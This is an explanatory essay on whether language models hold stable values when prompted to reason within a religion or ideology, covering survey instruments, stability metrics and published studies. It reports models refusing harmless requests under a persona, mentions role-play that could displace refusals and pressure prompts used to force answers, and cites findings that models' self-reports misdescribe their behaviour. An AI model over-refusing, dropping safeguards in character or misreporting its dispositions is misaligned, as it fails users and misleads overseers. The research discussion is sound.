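# Do language models hold stable values when asked to reason within an ideology or religion?

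## What it means to ask a model to reason within a worldview

People often ask large language models to answer from a particular point of view. A user may want to know how a Catholic would judge a case of assisted dying, or what a libertarian should think of a tax on sugar. The answers often differ from those the same model gives when it isn't assigned a point of view. Researchers in computer science, political science and philosophy have studied these differences because they bear on whether a model has values of its own or only reproduces whichever values the request calls for.

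A *framework* is any worldview, religion, ideology or moral theory that a model is told to reason from, and a *framework prompt* is the instruction to do so (for example, "judge this by Islamic law"). A *persona* is a character or identity that the model is told to adopt. Some personas include a framework. A Calvinist minister does, but a ship's cook probably doesn't. A model's *default position* is the answer it gives without a framework or a persona.

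### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they train a neural network on an enormous body of text to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the network's billions of numerical weights so that the correct tokens would have been slightly more probable. The text includes scripture, party manifestos, philosophy papers and many arguments between strangers. To predict all of it well, the network has to learn how both Thomists and Marxists argue. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. Given the opening of a sermon, it carries on with the sermon. It has no settled manner and no default position that one could easily identify.

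Post-training turns the base model into an assistant with a characteristic manner and values. Developers train it on sample conversations. They then typically have it produce many answers, have human raters or other models score them, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A company's opinions about good conduct directly shape the model at this stage. Anthropic has written a long description of the character it wants its Claude models to have, which it calls a constitution. Claude uses this to generate training material, including conversations where the document might be relevant and rankings of possible responses. Training a model on one behaviour can also change its behaviour in very different situations. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) fear that a model trained to recommend professional help whenever an emotional topic comes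 up, even when this does the person no good, would generalise to being the kind of entity that protects itself before it helps anyone. If they are right, a model's default position on a moral question may owe a good deal to training unrelated to that question.

A system prompt is text that a business places before the conversation, usually where the user can't see it. A Bible-study app might open with "You are a Reformed pastor", and the model would then play that role for every user. The model processes the system prompt, the user's messages and its own earlier replies as one long sequence, with markers to distinguish them, and post-training has taught it to give the system prompt particular importance. A framework prompt can go in the system prompt or in the user's own message. In either place, it affects the model's replies only as part of the text the model is processing and leaves the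 weights unchanged. Further training on a tradition's writings changes the weights, so it affects every later conversation.

Repeated runs of the same question can produce different answers, because a model does not output a word directly. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every possible next token, and the software converts the scores into probabilities, usually by

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

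where $T$ is a setting known as the temperature. The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a model must reply "agree" or "disagree" to a moral claim, and the probabilities at $T=1$ are 0.6 and 0.4. Ten runs will give about six agreements. Halving the temperature squares the odds, from 1.5 to 2.25, so that "agree" now comes up about 69% of the time. Near zero it comes up every time, and a slight lean looks like a firm view. Even then some variation can remain, since servers process many requests together and tiny rounding differences may tip a close choice. A model that reasons at length before it answers has more room to diverge, because one different word early on can send the rest of the reasoning elsewhere. A single answer is therefore one draw from a distribution, and a changed answer under a framework prompt means little until a researcher knows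 how much the answers vary without one.

### Explaining, judging and speaking as an adherent

"Reason as a Muslim would" can mean at least three things. Suppose Yusuf wants to lend his sister $10,000 at interest to open a bakery, and to get $10,500 back after a year.

A user might ask the model to explain what the tradition teaches, such as what Islamic law holds about interest. A good answer would include the Qur'an's ban on *riba* and the view of most jurists that this covers any increase a lender stipulates in advance on a loan. It should probably also include the minority view that the ban is narrower. Muhammad Sayyid Tantawi, as Egypt's grand mufti, approved fixed returns on some state investment certificates in 1989.

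The user might instead ask the model to judge the case by the tradition's standards, which requires applying the rule to the facts to decide whether Yusuf may make this loan under Islamic law. On the majority view, the extra $500 is *riba*, so he may not. He could, however, invest in the bakery as a partner, taking an agreed share of the profits and bearing the risk of loss.

Finally, the user might ask the model to speak as an adherent, with a prompt such as "You are Yusuf, a devout man, and your sister has just offered you the $500." The model then replies in the first person, perhaps "I can't take that from you. It would be wrong."

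These requests differ in what the resulting sentences claim. Explanations and judgements by a standard carry a stated or implied prefix, such as *according to Islamic law*. A sentence with this prefix can be true whoever says it, so an atheist can teach canon law without contradiction. Suppose the model's default position is that a 5% loan between consenting adults is acceptable. The model can also say that Islamic law forbids the loan without changing that position. When the model speaks as Yusuf, "It would be wrong" has no prefix, and on its face it contradicts the default position. Whether the contradiction matters depends on whether the sentence counts as an assertion or as part of a performance.

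They also go wrong in different ways. One can check an explanation against texts and scholars, but a judgement by a standard is harder to check because traditions leave gaps. Where jurists disagree, the framework prompt does not by itself determine the verdict, and the model may well fall back on the default position that the prompt was supposed to set aside. Speech in the person of an adherent can be judged against what adherents typically say or against what the tradition teaches, and the two can differ. Many observant Muslims, for example, keep interest-bearing bank accounts. A model that imitates a typical believer's survey answer may well disagree with one that states Islamic law, though both follow the instruction "answer as a Muslim".

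OpenAI estimates that ChatGPT receives about 70 million requests about religion a week, according to *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly; most are about Islam* (2026), by a Christian Post reporter who reviewed the company's analysis. Between September 2025 and September 2026, 45% of the requests concerned Islam, 34% Christianity, 4% Hinduism, 2% Judaism and 1% Buddhism, so Islam had the largest share but not the majority stated in the headline. About 22 million requests a week were for help in studying religious texts, 16 million concerned practices and holidays, and a similar number concerned beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance.

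The 70 million figure does not count framework prompts specifically. Help with a difficult passage is mostly explanation, and OpenAI's categories do not separate questions about what a faith holds from requests to be told what to do according to that faith. The topic of a request also does not reveal the user's own faith. *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible*, in Christian Today, points out that some people may be asking about a religion other than their own. *OpenAI's Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests* (Tejeda y Moreno, 2026) asks how the company recognises a request as religious. That matters most for small traditions such as modern Paganism, whose practices a classifier could easily mislabel. Still, OpenAI's researchers write that people use ChatGPT to learn how their own traditions approach particular questions, which comes close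 to asking for judgement by a standard, and even a small share of 70 million would be a lot of such judgements.

### What two developers prescribe

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long documents on how their models should behave, and both deal with answers from an assigned point of view.

Askell and colleagues apply Claude's honesty rules to sincere assertions, which are first-person claims that something is true. A performative assertion is one that both parties know is not a direct expression of the speaker's own view, so Claude does not lie when it writes a persuasive essay or plays a role at a user's request. Askell and colleagues treat answers given within a practice in much the same way, as long as the context makes that framing clear. For example, if a user asks what a tarot card means, Claude can give the meaning without discussing whether tarot predicts anything, and the user can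 still ask about that directly.

By this reasoning, explaining the law of *riba* and judging Yusuf's loan by it are like reading the card, and speaking as Yusuf is performance. None of the three commits Claude to a view about interest. But the reasoning depends on the user knowing that Claude is answering within a worldview or playing a part, and a system prompt can hide this. If an advice app's hidden instructions assign the model a theological standpoint, a user may mistake its verdicts for its unprompted opinion.

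Anthropic also limits what a role may do. Operators, its word for the businesses that build on its models, can give Claude another name and personality, but they may not use the role to make Claude abandon its core principles. A persona is meant to leave Claude's underlying character unchanged. Askell and colleagues want Claude to have "good personal values" as a person can while also being very good at a job. They are aiming at value commitments, which are lasting dispositions to judge and act by a value.

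OpenAI's Model Spec, the counterpart to Anthropic's constitution, is based instead on a chain of command that ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one that its models should pursue autonomously. If the models used OpenAI's view of what is good for society to decide which instructions to obey, the company would end up judging moral questions on a very broad scale.

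Objectivity in this scheme is a default that users and developers can override, steering the model's point of view as they like within safety limits. A model may adjust its tone on a hint, but it should depart from objectivity only on an explicit instruction, so that the shift is visible to the person who asked for it. A user who mentions being Muslim should presumably get the same account of the economics of interest as anyone else, unless they ask for a Muslim jurist's reply. OpenAI also promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, including ChatGPT, but this promise does not cover other companies' apps. OpenAI last revised the Model Spec on August 18, 2026. The summary in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises but no change to the objectivity default.

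The two companies would therefore interpret the same experimental result differently if a framework prompt greatly changed a model's answers. OpenAI would see the model as working as designed, as long as the instruction was explicit and the answers stayed within safety limits. Anthropic's interpretation would depend on whether the model's underlying principles had also changed, which may not be clear from the answers alone.

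Finding out what the models actually do requires testing them, because neither document is evidence of it. Anthropic warns readers of the gap between its intentions and reality. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec for behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models. It also acknowledges that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

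### Three questionnaires

Much of that testing relies on instruments that their designers made for human beings, and three of them recur.

The Political Compass Test is an online test with 62 propositions on economic and social matters. Each has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The test converts the answers into a position on two axes, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian.

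The Moral Foundations Questionnaire comes from the psychologists Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and their colleagues, who hold that moral judgement draws on several distinct concerns. The original version covers care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Respondents rate how relevant different considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, and how far they agree with moral statements.

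Shalom Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire measures values indirectly. Respondents read short portraits of people, such as someone who thinks it is important to be rich, and rate how much each person is like them. The ratings yield scores for basic values, ten in the best-known version, including security, tradition, benevolence and power.

Researchers typically present such items to a model as forced choices, where it must pick one of a few fixed options. They can then compare the model's scores in its default position and under a framework prompt. These scores are convenient, but they don't distinguish between Yusuf's three cases. If a model told to answer as a Muslim marks "strongly agree" beside "charging interest is wrong", its score is the same whether it is reporting Islamic law, predicting what a typical believer would tick, or playing a part.

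## What would count as a stable value commitment

A model that ticks "strongly agree" beside "charging interest is wrong" has produced an *expressed value*, meaning a value that can be read off its output, whatever lies behind it. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) collected such values in *Values in the Wild*. They took 700,000 conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude in one week of February 2025, kept the 308,210 in which the reply needed significant interpretation, and had Claude label the values in those. They counted as a value any normative consideration that appeared to influence a reply, judging from the replies alone and claiming nothing about the model's inner workings. Their list has 3,307 values, including "filial piety" and "architectural clarity".

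A *value commitment* is a lasting disposition, so it should also help to predict how a model will judge and act in other situations. Psychologists and philosophers describe people's values in a similar way. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) lists, as one of the main features of values, that they transcend specific actions and situations. Honesty, for example, may matter to someone at work, in sport and with strangers. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, describes valuing as an attitude that grounds stable motivations, emotions and habits of deliberation. Both accounts include feeling, but there is no agreed way to check a language model for it, so a definition that researchers can apply to models has to leave feeling out.

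### Preference, belief and style

A preference ranks options, so if a model picks waffles over eggs, we can infer little about its other choices. A value provides a reason that also applies to unfamiliar options. Someone who cares about fairness, for example, can use it to compare two tax plans they have never seen before. A value can also conflict with a preference, as when Yusuf wants an extra $500 but thinks it would be wrong to take it.

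Belief is harder to separate from value. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a philosophical paper about AI agents, quotes Robert Stalnaker's definitions of belief and desire, each of which depends on the other. Someone who desires a thing is inclined to act in ways that would help bring it about if their beliefs were true. Someone who believes a thing is inclined to act in ways that would help satisfy their desires if that thing and their other beliefs were true. Values seem to involve both belief and desire, and *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989) starts from the puzzle this creates. The judgement that an act is right seems to express a belief, but it also seems to bring some motive for doing the act, and motives consist partly of desires.

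The puzzle is mostly theoretical for people, because those who call something wrong usually have some inclination to avoid it. But a language model may have learned when people call a loan wrong, well enough to apply the word to new cases, without having any tendency to act accordingly.

Style is how a model presents an answer. The values that Huang and colleagues found most often were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%), followed by clarity and thoroughness. A model can be professional, clear and thorough while arguing either side of almost any question. If it keeps its polite caveats while arguing first as a Marxist and then as a libertarian, its style has stayed the same, but its values may have changed.

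### Belief in a functional sense

One objection to crediting a model with a disposition to judge is that models don't judge or believe anything. Researchers often set this aside by using "belief" in a functional sense. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) count a model as believing something insofar as treating it that way helps to explain and predict its behaviour. Interpretationism, a theory in the philosophy of mind, holds that this is all belief amounts to, even in people. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) point out that, on this theory, very simple creatures could have beliefs without being conscious or intelligent.

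Most philosophers don't accept that the right sort of behaviour is enough for belief. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, therefore uses the interpretationist's test to define a *quasi-belief* instead. A system has a quasi-belief that p if one can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes p, which leaves open whether it really believes p. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes his admission that quasi-beliefs are "cheap", in the sense that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has one about the shape of the flat.

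Behaviour that is too erratic supports no interpretation of what a model values. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats stability as the crucial question: are a model's outputs stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals? It finds the behaviour of models in games suggestive but not decisive.

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, goes further and offers conditions. He writes "belief*", with an asterisk, for belief without any commitment about consciousness. A model has the belief* that p if it

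- consistently outputs p when someone asks about p directly;
- often brings p in where it bears on something else;
- rarely denies p or professes ignorance of it;
- commonly draws the obvious consequences of p when they matter;
- keeps all this up unless it meets new evidence against p.

When he asked ChatGPT 4.5 in early 2025 whether waffles are better than eggs, it sometimes said yes, sometimes said no and sometimes declined to choose, so it probably had no belief* on the matter. He found models much steadier on widely shared knowledge, such as the capital of France.

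Congdon objects that a user can tell a model to act as a villain and its quasi-beliefs "invert instantly". On this view, anything a single prompt can displace is a context-dependent prediction and hardly a psychological state. I think this conclusion is hasty.

Schwitzgebel notes that a method actor's ordinary dispositions are masked while he prepares a part. A convincing performance as Iago doesn't show that the actor has no views about betrayal. Similarly, if a model acts villainous because it was told to play a villain, that isn't evidence against anything it quasi-believes. The change would count as instability if the model stayed villainous after the role-play ended, or became villainous without being told to.

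It also matters whose commitment is being tested. Keeling and Street (2026) use the word *characters* for the person-like things that a model simulates, and ask whether characters have beliefs and desires. Jonathan Birch, whose position they discuss, denies that they do, because several models may help simulate one character within a single conversation. Chalmers ties his quasi-agents to individual threads of conversation, so a villain in one thread and an assistant in another are different quasi-agents, and each could hold stable values. An experimenter doesn't need to settle these metaphysical questions, but does have to decide whether to look for commitments in the assistant or in everything the weights can produce.

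### Five measurable properties

Let $a(q,w,f)$ be a model's answer, as a number on a fixed scale, to question $q$ in wording $w$ under framework $f$. When $f=0$, there is no framework, so $a(q,w,0)$ is the model's default position in one wording. Let $\bar a(q,f)$ be the average of $a(q,w,f)$ over wordings, and let the target $t(q,f)$ be the average answer of people who hold the framework.

*Wording stability* is how little the answer changes when only the wording does. The gap between the highest and lowest answers measures its opposite, the wording spread:

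$$W(q,f)=\max_w a(q,w,f)-\min_w a(q,w,f)$$

The spread across wordings has to be compared with the variation between runs of a single wording. In the 42-question worldview survey that Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave to eight models without a system prompt, two runs of the same model chose different options 13% of the time on average, compared with 22% for two different models. A rewording that changed 13% of the answers in such a survey would not show an effect of wording.

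*Steerability* is how far a framework moves the answer from the default in the intended direction:

$$S(q,f)=\big(\bar a(q,f)-\bar a(q,0)\big)\times\operatorname{sign}\big(t(q,f)-\bar a(q,0)\big)$$

The sign is $+1$ if adherents score higher than the default and $-1$ if they score lower, so a move away from the adherents' score is negative.

*Inertia* is the pull of the default across frameworks. For each of $n$ frameworks, take the share of the distance from default to target that the model failed to cover, and average the shares:

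$$I(q)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_f \frac{t(q,f)-\bar a(q,f)}{t(q,f)-\bar a(q,0)}$$

An inertia of zero means no pull towards the default, and one means the answers didn't move at all. Frameworks whose adherents already agree with the default are excluded because the denominator would be zero. With a single framework, inertia is only steerability restated, since it measures the part of the distance the model didn't cover. Distinguishing a pull towards the default from a poor grasp of one worldview requires several frameworks, preferably on both sides of the default.

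*Fidelity* is how closely the answer matches the target. It is easier to measure its opposite, the error $E(q,f)=|\bar a(q,f)-t(q,f)|$. The target $t(q,f)$ is the adherents' average, but an experimenter who cares about doctrine can instead use a score that scholars derive from the texts.

*Return* is whether the default reappears once the framework is gone. Writing $f\to0$ for the condition after its removal, the distance from a full return is

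$$R(q,f)=|\bar a(q,f\to0)-\bar a(q,0)|$$

A model that has been prompted to reason within an ideology or religion is almost certain to return fully to its usual answers in a new conversation, because the prompt doesn't change its weights. A test is informative if researchers withdraw the instruction but keep the earlier exchange in the conversation, then check whether the model still returns to those answers.

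### A die-roller, an actor, a lecturer and a believer

Four imaginary people rate how wrong it is to charge one's sister interest, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (gravely). They answer two wordings of the question for themselves, then as a Muslim would, then as a libertarian would, and then for themselves again. Suppose the average Muslim says 9 and the average libertarian says 3.

The die-roller picks each answer by rolling a ten-sided die. The actor thinks that charging a sister interest is fairly wrong, and can play anyone. The lecturer in comparative religion has no opinion about interest and says 5 out of professional habit, but has studied what Muslims and libertarians think. The believer agrees with the actor for religious reasons, but cannot describe other outlooks fairly. He suspects that Muslims are less strict than they claim and that libertarians secretly feel guilty.

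These are their answers, with one number for each wording. All the figures are constructed.

| Respondent | No framework | As a Muslim | As a libertarian | Framework removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die-roller | 3, 9 | 8, 2 | 7, 1 | 10, 4 |
| Actor | 7, 7 | 9, 9 | 3, 3 | 7, 7 |
| Lecturer | 5, 5 | 9, 9 | 3, 3 | 5, 5 |
| Believer | 7, 7 | 8, 8 | 5, 5 | 7, 7 |

The formulas then give these scores, averaged over conditions where there are several:

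| Respondent | Wording spread | Steerability | Inertia | Fidelity error | Distance from return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die-roller | 6 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Actor | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lecturer | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Believer | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The believer's scores are calculated from his default of 7. When reasoning as a Muslim, he should have risen by 2 points but rose by 1. When reasoning as a libertarian, he should have fallen by 4 points but fell by 2. He moved 1.5 points on average, and each time he moved half as far as he should have.

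The actor and the lecturer have identical scores, though only the actor has a commitment about interest. She can still give a perfect libertarian answer because she is performing. The lecturer's answers are perfectly consistent, but they come only from knowledge and a habit of saying 5. So neither high steerability nor perfect stability is evidence of whether someone has a commitment.

The believer holds the same view as the actor but scores quite differently because he is less skilled at portraying other people's views. Suppose he had caricatured his neighbours instead of pulling their answers towards his own, and had answered 10 as a Muslim and 1 as a libertarian. His fidelity error would still be 1.5, but his steerability would rise to 4.5 and his inertia would fall to −0.5, with no change in the strength of his own convictions.

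The die-roller's inertia of 0.83 is higher than the believer's because instructions don't affect a die. Averaging makes the die look even more stable. Over thousands of throws per condition, every average approaches 5.5, so a researcher who worked only with those averages would find no wording spread, no steerability, an inertia of 1 and a perfect return. A person with firmly moderate values would produce the same results, and the researcher could tell the two apart only by the variation between single answers.

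A model can also express a coherent set of values without being committed to them, because a one-sentence prompt can produce that coherence. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) gave six models, including GPT-4, a 57-item version of Schwartz's values questionnaire 300 times for each kind of prompt. It looked for correlations like those in human populations, where people who prize power tend to care less about benevolence. A plain prompt didn't produce them. Telling the model in one sentence to answer as a person with a particular value, and varying that value from run to run, produced correlations close to the human ones. The lack of correlations under the plain prompt is only weak evidence against stable values, because the correlations describe differences between people. One person with stable values who took the test 300 times wouldn't show them, since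 her scores would hardly vary.

Models can be better at identifying the action that fits a value than at acting as someone who holds it. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compares two instructions on the same items: select the action that best reflects a given value, or take on the persona of someone who holds that value and act accordingly. Models did consistently worse with the persona, by up to 6.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper calls this "role-play resistance", which suggests that the models were drawn back to their default behaviour. But the drop could also occur because playing a part is harder. To distinguish these explanations, one would need to know whether the wrong choices leaned towards what the model does by default.

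### Stated opinion and conduct

When their sisters actually ask for money, the actor lends it without interest, while the lecturer may do the same or charge 5%. No one could have predicted which from the answers, so this kind of conduct has to be measured separately. For a language model, it includes refusing a harmful request or choosing between two suppliers during a purchasing task.

The notation still works if $a$ is 1 when the model refuses and 0 when it complies, but high steerability may no longer be a good result. A user who asks for a libertarian's opinion wants the model to be highly steerable, but hardly anyone wants a model to drop its refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent when told to play a villain.

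Lopez-Sola and colleagues measured models' opinions and refusals under the same prompts. The prompt "You are a philosopher" shifted the models' survey answers towards a spiritualist view of reality but left the proportion of safe replies to 300 hazardous science requests mostly unchanged. A prompt that made the model a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes shifted more opinions and sharply raised the proportion of safe replies. But the models also refused many more harmless requests, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", so much of the increase came from refusing more requests of all kinds rather than from firmer principles.

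There is little good evidence that asking a model what it would do can replace such tests. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' accounts of themselves with their measured behaviour, and finds that other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (+0.35 against +0.24 on the paper's measure). Answers about capable AI agents in general predicted behaviour just as well as answers about the model itself. The models' answers seem to reflect a theory of how AI behaves and very little self-knowledge. However, the paper cites earlier studies in which stated values did predict behaviour in specific settings.

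*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) considers whether its measure of behaviour is too noisy for any self-report to match. Human raters and a separate judging procedure agreed fairly well about how guarded each model was, with a correlation of 0.63, but the models' own reports of guardedness correlated at −0.14 with the human ratings. Noise in those ratings would still allow correlations of up to 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) finds something similar within single models. For several traits, the more strongly a model endorsed a statement, the less it generally showed the corresponding behaviour.

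None of this means that the conduct is random. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had four small and mid-sized models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products, each with four attributes rated low, medium or high. From the choices they estimated how much weight a model gave to each attribute, using the equation

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_{k=1}^{4}\beta_k d_k$$

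where $p$ is the probability of choosing option A, $d_k$ is A's advantage over B on attribute $k$, and $\beta_k$ is the weight. The fitted equations predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems. When the models named the attribute that had mattered most, they agreed with the equation only 61% of the time. The equation is a reconstruction and could itself be wrong about what drove a choice. Even so, the choices followed a pattern that the models' stated reasons captured only in part, and a researcher looking for commitments would do better to start from the choices.

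A model can behave consistently without holding a stable value. If a company places a filter in front of a model to block any message containing certain words, the refusals will persist whatever persona the model adopts, but they don't show a commitment to preventing harm. A model with that commitment should also turn down a dangerous request phrased in innocent language, answer a harmless one that sounds alarming, and take care in tasks where nobody has mentioned harm.

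## Whether answers survive a change of wording

Early tests that didn't assign models an ideology or religion found that answers changed a great deal when questions were reworded. Tests on larger and newer models mostly find smaller changes, although the answer format can still affect answers considerably.

### The Political Compass Test, forced and unforced

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the twelve papers that had given the Political Compass Test to language models by February 2024. These papers usually placed GPT-3.5 on the libertarian left. Ten of them forced the models to choose one of the test's answers, and only three checked robustness by any means other than repeating the same prompts.

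Röttger and colleagues first gave ten models the 62 propositions and four options without pressing them to choose. The models were three sizes of Llama 2, three models with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable weights), and two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Three of the GPT models never picked an option, and the fourth did so once. The most compliant model, an early Mistral, picked one only about three-quarters of the time. In a sample of 100 replies that didn't pick an option, the models emphasised that they could not express an opinion in 95% and argued both sides in 63%. They refused to answer in only 6%.

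The researchers then applied pressure in steps, from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 now picked an option at least 80% of the time, while GPT-4 still hardly ever did. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped complying when the threats began. A test score therefore describes what a model picks under a particular kind of pressure, when it picks an option.

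Röttger and colleagues tested the effect of rewording on GPT-3.5 and the compliant Mistral. They kept the propositions, the options and the threat about the job, and varied only the opening question, in ten ways. GPT-3.5 scored (−1.5, −1.9) when asked how it "perceives" the propositions and (−3.2, −4.4) when asked to "state your opinion". Negative numbers mean left on the first axis and libertarian on the second. The gap between the two scores is bigger than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own chart for 2020. Both models stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant under all ten wordings, but GPT-3.5 switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 14.

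Finally, the models had to take a clear stance in their own words, in settings such as a blog or a podcast. GPT-4 sorted the replies into agreement, disagreement and neither, and matched human labels at least 99% of the time. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing in the multiple-choice format to mostly disagreeing in free text on 19 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23, while neither model switched the other way on any proposition.

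Röttger and colleagues note that most of these changes were towards the libertarian right. But because they all run from agreement to disagreement, they look more like a general tendency to disagree than a change of politics. In a sample of 200 free-text replies, 79% disagreed with the proposition. A model that disagrees with nearly everything will move right on "Land shouldn't be a commodity to be bought and sold" and left on "The rich are too highly taxed", so its net movement depends largely on which propositions it previously agreed with.

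### One proposition in three forms

The test includes the proposition "Sex outside marriage is usually immoral." GPT-3.5 agreed with it in the forced-choice version, where the prompt contains the question "What are your thoughts on the following proposition", the four options and the threat about the job.

The paraphrased version asks for the model's "view" and is otherwise unchanged. With this wording, GPT-3.5 disagreed. If agreement counts as 1 and disagreement as 0, the wording spread $W$ for this item is 1, the maximum.

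In the open-ended version, the model writes a blog post giving its opinion of the same proposition. Suppose the post argues that sex outside marriage is wrong when it betrays a spouse and is otherwise a private matter. A reader can see what the writer objects to and why, but the classifier reduces the post to one word, probably "disagree", because the proposition includes the word "usually".

The imaginary post also suggests how the first two answers could differ without any change in values. "Sex outside marriage" can mean adultery or sex between unmarried people, and many who condemn the first accept the second. If this ambiguity made GPT-3.5 about equally likely to give either answer, a trivial change to the prompt could change its answer.

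### Three assumptions behind a survey

Changing the format also changed the answers of much larger models. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They examined three assumptions that researchers make when they use surveys to measure a model's cultural values.

One assumption behind tests of a model's values is stability, meaning that the measured values belong to the model and not to the design of the test. Khan and colleagues took 180 questions from international opinion surveys and either reversed the order of the options or changed whether the model replied with an option's number or its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between the answers of 15 countries. A change of format can therefore shift a model's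 answers by more than the typical variation between countries. The study doesn't show that people would have shifted less, because no human respondents answered in both formats.

In a less direct experiment, GPT-4o rewrote job application cover letters in opposed cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models judged 600 pairs of them. The researchers varied four things: whether the model compared the letters or rated each separately, how many points the scale had, which role the model played, and whether it gave reasons before its rating. Of the 24 effects, one for each variation on each of six cultural dimensions, 13 were significant at the 1% level. Changing the number of points had effects of at most 0.088, but asking for reasons first had an effect of 0.770 on the preference between long-term and short-term orientation. However, asking for reasons first is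 not a trivial change. The two letters in a pair also had the same content, so the models may have had little preference to begin with.

Another assumption, extrapolability, is that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others. Khan and colleagues had the models answer a 24-question survey as people from 65 countries would, and grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions. They then regrouped the countries using fewer dimensions. With only one or two, the new groups matched the originals little better than chance. Human data showed the same pattern, so a few answers are a poor basis for inferring the whole outlook of either a person or a model.

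The last is steerability. When the models were told to answer as people from a given country, their answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from one another. An optimised prompt with worked examples reduced the ratio to 1.94. Some of this gap probably comes from averaging, since a country's score averages many people, and averages lie closer together than individual answers do.

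Khan and colleagues also re-examined a finding by Mazeika and colleagues, who had made GPT-4o choose between pairs of outcomes and found that it values lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues also found a ranking of 11 countries when they used a four-point scale with no midpoint, but GPT-4o chose "No preference" in every comparison when they used a five-point scale. They didn't calculate how many lives in one country the model would trade for lives in another, as Mazeika and colleagues did, but their result shows that forced choice can produce a ranking even when a model is nearly indifferent.

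A model's neutral answer is not necessarily truer than its forced choice. Post-training could teach a model to declare all lives equal while leaving a slight lean that affects where it sends its only ambulance. Forced choice is a reasonable way to look for such a lean, as long as nobody reports the result as a considered opinion. But it is a poor guide to what the model would say in ordinary conversation. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) points out that a model that would tell a real user it has no opinion must still pick an option in a forced-choice test, and the researcher then records that pick as a preference.

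### A more favourable result

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, found that large models' answers were fairly consistent across paraphrases, across related questions on a topic, between multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and across English, Chinese, German and Japanese. The large models were GPT-4o and several open models with at least 34 billion parameters, including the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. The study used GPT-4 to write some 8,000 questions, counting paraphrases and translations, on more than 300 topics, including controversial ones such as euthanasia and uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving.

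For multiple-choice questions, they looked at the probability that a model gave to each option and not only at its pick. Let $P_i$ be the probabilities under wording $i$, and let $C$ be the distribution that is closest on average to all the $P_i$. The inconsistency is the average over wordings of

$$d(P_i,C)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_x P_i(x)\ln\frac{P_i(x)}{M(x)}+\tfrac12\sum_x C(x)\ln\frac{C(x)}{M(x)}}$$

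where $x$ runs over the options and $M$ is halfway between $P_i$ and $C$. Identical answers score 0. A complete reversal between two options scores 0.46. (The formula in the paper omits the square root, but this maximum requires it.)

The large models were at least as consistent as the 165 people who took part. Across related questions on American topics, people averaged 0.29 and Llama 3 averaged 0.19, where lower scores mean more consistent answers. Llama 3 scored 0 on women's rights but about 0.4 on euthanasia, which is close to a complete reversal. Models were usually somewhat less consistent in open-ended answers than in multiple-choice ones. In a separate test, steering failed. Adding the name of one of Schwartz's values to a relevant questionnaire item moved the answers less than adding the name of an unrelated value.

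The comparison with people probably overstates the models' relative consistency. Moore and colleagues had no probabilities for their human participants, so they counted each human answer as 0 or 1. A nearly undecided person who changed her mind between two wordings would get an inconsistency score of 0.46, while a model that moved from 52% to 48% in favour would get 0.014.

Base models looked more consistent than the assistants made from them, perhaps partly because a model that stays near even odds can't show a large change. On American topics, the base version of Llama 3 never scored above 0.20, while the assistant version reached 0.45.

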